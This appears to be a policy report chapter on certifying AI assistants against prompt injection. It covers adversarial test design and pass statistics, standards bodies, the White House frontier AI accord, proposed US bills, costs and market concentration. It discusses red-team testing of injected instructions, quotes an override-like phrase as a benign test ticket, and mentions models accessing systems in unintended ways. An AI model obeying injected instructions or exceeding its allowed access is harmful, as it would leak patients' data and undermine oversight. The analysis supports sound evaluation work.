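| Fixed attacks | 600 separately written scenarios from a named edition, half of them secret |
| Adaptive attacks | Two qualified testers for five days each |
| Repetition | Five runs per scenario; one success in five counts as a success |
| Scoring | A planted phrase appears in the reply; people check a sample |
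| Pass rule | At most one successful scenario in 600, and ACME repairs whatever the testers find |
| Usefulness | The assistant correctly handles at least 95% of 1,000 ordinary tickets |
| Expiry | A new model, a new tool or a new edition of the attacks |

The pass rule comes from the same calculation as ACME's leak threshold. With one success in 600, the upper 95% bound on the success rate is about 0.8%, and with two it is just over 1%, so a limit of 1% allows at most one success.

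That calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, so the standard has to specify how testers write them. Suppose a laboratory takes ten attacks, rewords each one 30 times and reports no successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the bound would be just under 1%. But if the versions of each attack tend to succeed or fail together, the laboratory has effectively tried only ten attacks, and the bound is about 26%.

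The standard must also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 tickets has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance is still almost 10%. A limit on tickets per sender may therefore protect patients as well as a better model would, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. The test should include any such limit.

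The ordinary tickets in the usefulness test should include awkward ones, such as one from a patient who writes "please ignore my previous message" because the pain has gone.

No fixed test can prove that a system resists attackers who keep inventing new methods. Safe makers have long faced the same problem. The American safety organisation UL rates some safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with specified tools. A 15-minute rating doesn't show whether a safe would withstand a two-hour attack, but it still helps buyers compare safes and decide how often a guard should walk past. A certificate for prompt injection could likewise state how much effort the assistant withstood. However, an attacker can send the same text to every hospital at once, whereas a thief who learns to open a safe still has to visit each building.

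### Fast private standards and slow public ones

EN 18286 took about 41 months to get from the Commission's request to the Official Journal. AIUC-1, which is revised quarterly, could go through 13 revisions in that time. A process that takes 41 months is much too slow for a list of current attacks.

Consensus bodies can sometimes work quickly. EN 304 223 began as an ETSI technical specification in April 2025 and became a European standard that December, after a three-month approval procedure. But it built on a code of practice that the British government had already written, and it didn't address the difficult question of thresholds.

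Defenders of slow standards usually argue that more people have a say in them. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment on the European committee's drafts, including the trade union confederation ETUC. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. AIUC, by contrast, can change its standard without the agreement of unions, consumers or patients.

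The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory says the European process is not open enough. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* sets out the resulting inquiry. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint argued that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of participants or the minutes of their meetings. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A right to comment is also less useful to a patients' group with one part-time expert than to a company that can send somebody to every meeting.

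The private standards are also easier to access. AIUC-1 and the AI Controls Matrix are free to read, while ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 34 pages of TS 42119-2, and the German standards body DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. These prices are trivial for ACME but not for a patient who wants to know what a certificate covers. EN 304 223 is free, so standards developed by consensus don't have to be sold. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give access to four harmonised standards, because such standards form part of EU law.

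The slow standards have a clear advantage in legal effect. No private standard, however good, creates a presumption of conformity, and AIUC-1 binds ACME only if a contract requires it.

It is probably best to divide the work by how fast each part goes out of date. A consensus standard could define prompt injection, the statistics, the scoring and the report, since these should stay valid for years. A smaller group could publish a new edition of the attacks every quarter, under rules for admitting members and retiring old attacks. The legal difficulty is that the Commission reviews a particular text before citing it, so it would have to decide whether a standard can rely on a list that changes after the review.

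### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

Until common standards exist, providers will face several overlapping ones. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document with those of another, can reduce the repeated work. If ACME has already shown an assessor its access logs for one standard, the crosswalk shows which requirements in another standard the same logs might meet. The Cloud Security Alliance supplies several crosswalks with its matrix, and ETSI (2025) mapped the AI Act to its own programme of work to look for gaps.

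Standards with matching headings can still require different tests. Suppose two standards have a section called "Resistance to prompt injection", but the first accepts a written description of ACME's filters while the second requires 600 simulated attacks. A crosswalk that only pairs headings would imply that a pass under the first counts under the second.

NIST published a more careful method for comparing requirements in 2024. The person making the comparison states whether two requirements are equal, one contains the other, they only overlap, or they have nothing in common. They also state whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the result of carrying out the requirements. Only a comparison of results is much use for certification, and it should also cover the sample size and the pass mark.

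Two standards can also each overlap with a third without overlapping with each other. Suppose standard A tests hidden instructions in tickets, B tests them in tickets and attachments, and C tests them only in attachments. A and C both overlap with B, but a pass under A provides no evidence for C.

Mutual recognition goes further than a crosswalk because one authority agrees to accept another's results. Often the authority accepts the other's assessors but keeps its own rules. For example, a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States lets American laboratories assess telecommunications equipment against EU requirements. The manufacturer avoids a second laboratory but still has to meet both sets of rules. Accreditation bodies recognise one another in much the same way. Their recognition makes it more likely that a foreign laboratory is competent, but it doesn't show that the laboratory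 ran the test the second hospital needs.

Accepting a foreign certificate as a whole requires agreement on the tests. About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates for secure IT products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Recognition generally stops at the second of seven assurance levels. It can go higher for product types where the countries have agreed a shared profile with detailed instructions for evaluators.

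AI assistants have no such profile yet, so the second hospital would do better to reuse individual results than to accept or reject ACME's whole certificate. It could accept the January leak test if the record includes the version, sample and pass rule, and ask for new tests in its own language and with its own permissions.

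## Who would require, pay for and oversee certification

The second hospital can ask ACME for more tests, but ACME will run them only if it expects to gain something. Providers could have a lasting reason to pay for certification if the law required it, customers insisted on it, or it brought better insurance terms or protection from lawsuits. Each of these incentives can also create demand for certificates that are easy to get.

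### What would make a provider pay

A legal duty to get certified reaches careless providers who would never volunteer. But a company that only wants to satisfy the law will hire the cheapest auditor whose signature the law accepts. If a thorough audit costs $40,000, a superficial one costs $10,000 and nobody can tell the reports apart, careful auditors lose business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from being undercut, as well as protecting the public. A-LIGN would benefit commercially from such a market, but parts of the SOC 2 market already have the problem he describes.

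Customers can require certification without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in public purchasing, with especially strong ones for health and defence. FedRAMP already gives cloud providers a reason to pay for assessment, because federal agencies are large customers. However, a purchasing officer may check only for a certification logo. A tender that names one private scheme also lets that scheme's owner raise its prices. The hospital can avoid both problems by specifying the result it needs, such as a leak rate below 0.5% on Polish tickets, measured since the last model change, and accepting evidence from any competent laboratory.

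An insurer can pay for certification indirectly, through a lower premium. Suppose ACME's insurer expects to pay out $30,000 a year in claims on the assistant, and certification would halve that. The insurer can then cut the premium by about $15,000 a year. If the certificate costs $40,000 a year, ACME won't buy it for the discount alone.

Insurers also have trouble pricing risks that many customers share. Take 1,000 providers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year they fail. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year, so they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the insurance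 start-up AIUC, want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests for such exclusions and to require explicit cover for AI risks in government contracts.

Protection from lawsuits is most valuable to companies that expect to be sued. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus.

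Full immunity for certificate holders would remove a reason to be careful. Suppose a $20,000 safeguard would prevent leaks that cost patients $100,000 on average. A company that had to compensate the patients would buy the safeguard, but immunity would remove its financial reason to do so. A milder rule would have courts presume that a certified provider took reasonable care and let patients prove otherwise. If the presumption covered only the tested version, ACME would have been without it from March until it tested the new model. Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, for researchers and auditors who examine AI systems in good faith.

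### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy the most capable models. The accord has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

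The accord itself contained no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. (Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI.)

| Layer | Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop models from accessing other systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
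| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The outside auditor therefore assesses a company's controls and does not certify that any model is safe. A company can follow its controls and still sell dangerous models. For example, it might require a senior manager's approval before releasing any model that fails a biosecurity test, and the manager could approve every one.

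The accord sets no common limit for the auditor to apply, and the companies' own minimum standards are due a month after they hire their auditors. This order lets an auditor object to a weak standard before it takes effect, but an auditor that helps write the standard will later assess its own work. The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, which Desai objected to, and the December deadlines don't include one for finishing the audits.

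ACME's assistant is not covered by the accord, though its model may come from a signatory. ACME would like to know whether that supplier tests each update and announces it beforehand. An auditor might well check this, but the auditor's report goes to the supplier's board committee, and none of the four commitments gives customers a right to see it.

The accord also does not penalise a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible, but expects that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" will slow nobody down while companies gain more from racing ahead than from safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees a path towards a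 standard for self-regulation. That view has some merit, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord accepts that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. It should be clear by February whether the companies have met their first deadlines, but the quality of the audits will be much harder to judge unless the companies publish the results.

### Routes proposed in law

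Policymakers, industry leaders and advocates have all called for independent assessment, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, but their proposals differ on who would make the final decision. The details below of three bills in Congress come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the news site Transformer. None of the three bills is law.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Consequence of failing |
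|---|---|---|
| Licensed private bodies, as in California's SB 813 of 2025 | Private organisations that the state approves | The developer can still sell but loses legal protection |
| FRONTIER Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer can't release an advanced model without approval |
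| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government can block a model, and the developer is liable for its unintended actions against third parties |
| UK roadmap | Private assurance firms | Customers decide |

Licensed private bodies could develop tests faster than a government agency. They can pay market salaries, revise their rules every quarter and compete to find faults that others miss, and the state would withdraw the licence of any that became lax. However, they may also compete for developers' fees by being lenient. To detect this, the state would need much of the technical expertise it hoped to get from them.

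The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without first setting binding federal safety standards. A regulator could then act on dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, but developers would have little idea beforehand what the regulator would block. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called the version before Congress in August a meaningful step forward, but warned that oversight would start too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Dated, signed evidence records would meet the second condition, so an investigator could read what a company knew at the time instead of relying on what its staff remember later.

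Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, makes the most sense where harm is irreversible. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo the harm. Requiring approval for ordinary AI products would be impractical because they change so often. In the earlier example, an assistant with five suppliers changed materially in about five months of each year. If 10,000 such products needed a new approval in each of those months, the regulator would have to make almost 50,000 decisions a year. Approval is therefore realistic only for a small number of very capable models.

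Evaluators stationed inside AI companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could see models the public never sees, including internal versions with fewer safeguards, and wouldn't depend on fees from the companies. American bank regulators already keep examiners at the largest banks, and they rotate the lead examiners after some years so that they don't adopt the bank's point of view. Liability would give developers another reason to fix faults that no evaluator had found. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Any of the bills would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. According to Duball, Trump still opposed federal AI legislation in September.

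Britain's plan relies on demand from customers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, which added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption disappear, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent firms are still a fairly small part of the market.

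The first steps in the Starmer government's roadmap were a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future assurance profession, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. That government ended in 2026, so the rest of the plan depends on its successor.

The best argument for the British approach is that nobody yet knows which tests predict failures, so a law passed now could make every provider use the wrong ones for years. Without such a law, assurance firms can try several methods, and customers can drop the useless ones. That works only if customers can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and many buyers in the SOC 2 market, which also grew quickly, could not.

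### Who should maintain the shared tools and the register

All these routes need test tools and a place to look up a certificate's status. Four kinds of organisation could maintain them:

| Owner | Example | Main source of money | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute, with Inspect | Taxes | Ministers, who can change its priorities or close it |
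| Non-profit consortium | MLCommons, with AILuminate | Members and testing fees | Members whose own products it tests |
| Standards body | ISO or ETSI | Members, and in some cases sales of standards | Companies that can send staff to every meeting |
| Company | AIUC, with AIUC-1 | Customers and investors | Customers who want to pass |

A government institute can give its tools away and doesn't depend on the companies it tests, but it may face political pressure. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that staff at the American centre for AI standards had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The request doesn't show that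 anyone changed a test result, but an informal reporting line might leave no record if a White House official asked the centre to delay a bad one. The three bills in Congress would put their new regulator in the same department, so the law itself would need to protect the regulator's independence.

Of the possible owners of test tools, a company can act fastest, but it can also drop a tool that no longer pays, as OpenAI did with its Evals platform. A standards body gives more people a say but is too slow to maintain software that changes every few days. Consortia and government institutes are therefore the most plausible owners, preferably with open-source code so that laboratories could keep using the last good version if a new owner weakened the tests.

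Shared tools could be maintained at little cost to each provider. Six engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, or $600 per provider if split among 2,000 certified providers. But any provider can use a free tool without contributing, so voluntary funding tends to fall short. A compulsory fee solves this, but if the maintainer charged it only on valid certificates, it would lose $600 with each certificate withdrawn and would profit from a test that everybody passes. Charging every applicant the same fee, pass or fail, avoids this problem.

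Control over changes to the shared tools matters more than the annual budget. Suppose the maintainer updates the tool that checks for leaked personal data so that it no longer mistakes order numbers for phone numbers, and 40 assistants that had failed now pass. The update may be a proper correction or a favour to the members who build those assistants. Before each release, the maintainer could publish the results from the old and new versions on a fixed set of saved replies. A panel with no products on the market would then have to approve any update that changes a certificate's status.

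The public register should have a separate owner that neither writes the tests nor sells certificates. A certifier that runs its own register can delay publishing a suspension that embarrasses it. Running the register takes little technical skill, so a standards or accreditation body could do the job even if it moved too slowly to maintain the tests.

Somebody also has to supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of American listed companies, and a levy on those companies pays for most of its work. An audit firm therefore can't cut the inspectors' budget by taking its business elsewhere,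 but politicians still can cut it. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to close the board and move its duties to another agency, though the change didn't become law. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published reviews of audit quality, which could begin without a new law.

### What an assessment costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000–7,500, bringing the total to 5–9% of the system's price. The study behind these estimates put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company that already has a quality management system avoids most of this cost, and large companies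 are more likely to have one.

Auditors' time is also a greater burden on small companies. The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, the standard for bodies that audit information security management, gave a starting point of five auditor days for an organisation with up to ten people and 18.5 days for one with about 1,000. That is half a day per person in a ten-person company and about nine minutes per person in the larger one.

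Shared tools reduce some of these costs and leave others alone. The following figures for a provider's own staff time are invented, but they show where the savings would come from:

| Task in the first year | Days with its own tools | Days with shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the scope, metrics and thresholds | 20 | 15 |
| Build and check the tests | 60 | 10 |
| Connect the tests to the assistant | 15 | 15 |
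| Answer the auditor's questions | 15 | 10 |
| Repair faults | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 90 |

At $600 a day, staff costs fall from $90,000 to $54,000. If the auditor charges $30,000 either way, the total falls by 30%, from $120,000 to $84,000. Most of the saving comes from not building the tests. Shared tools cannot repair a fault in ACME's product or determine what risk the hospital's patients should accept.

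Computing for automated tests is cheap compared with engineers' time. At the price Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small model on an ordinary GPU, a weekly test of a million tokens would cost about $62 a year. Even at 50 times that price, a year of tests would cost little more than five days of an engineer's time. Frequent automated tests therefore add little cost until one fails and somebody has to investigate.

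### Whether certification entrenches large firms

A provider with revenue of $1.5 million would spend 5.6% of it on the $84,000 certificate. A competitor with $150 million would spend less than 0.1%, even if its own certificate cost somewhat more. If every hospital demanded the certificate, some small providers would leave the market, and the rest would have to charge more. Large firms also have the staff to sit on the committees that write the standards, where they can propose requirements they already meet.

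There is evidence that heavy rules can have this effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. In the week after, the sites' use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in that market rose by 17%, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. The regulation isn't a certification scheme, and this was a short-term effect. But the websites, like the hospital, had to decide which suppliers they could trust, and the hospital may settle for the famous ones.

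One reply is that small providers are already at a disadvantage without certificates. A hospital that can't judge an assistant itself will buy from a company it has heard of, or send each supplier its own questionnaire with 300 questions. If ten hospitals each take up eight days of ACME's time this way, ACME spends 80 days on questionnaires and still has no recognised proof to show an eleventh. A recognised certificate would let an unknown company prove once that its product is good. This reply holds only if buyers drop their questionnaires, and they may instead ask ACME for both a certificate and a completed questionnaire.

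Lower fees for small companies also help. The AI Act requires assessors to reduce fees for smaller providers in proportion to their size. In 2025, Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate cost from £320 plus tax for an organisation with fewer than ten people to £600 for one with 250 or more. A nine-person company still paid about 15 times as much per head as a company with 250 people. But £320 is affordable, so the absolute price probably matters more to a small provider than how its price per head compares with a larger company's.

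Regulators could instead put the most expensive duties on the suppliers of large models and let companies like ACME reuse the evidence. ACME would then test only what it had added. This could make ACME depend on a competitor for evidence, because some model suppliers also sell their own support assistants. Such a supplier could delay giving ACME the evidence for three months while getting its own product certified on the first day. A scheme could prevent this by requiring every certified supplier to give all its customers the same evidence at the same time and price.

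How much certification favours large firms will depend mainly on how strict the requirements are for each use. A parcel shop could accept a self-assessment done with shared tools, which ACME's smallest competitor can afford. A hospital that gives an assistant access to patients' records has good reason to require an outside audit, even if fewer companies then bid for the contract. A small provider can leak a diagnosis as easily as a large one and is less likely to be able to compensate the patient.
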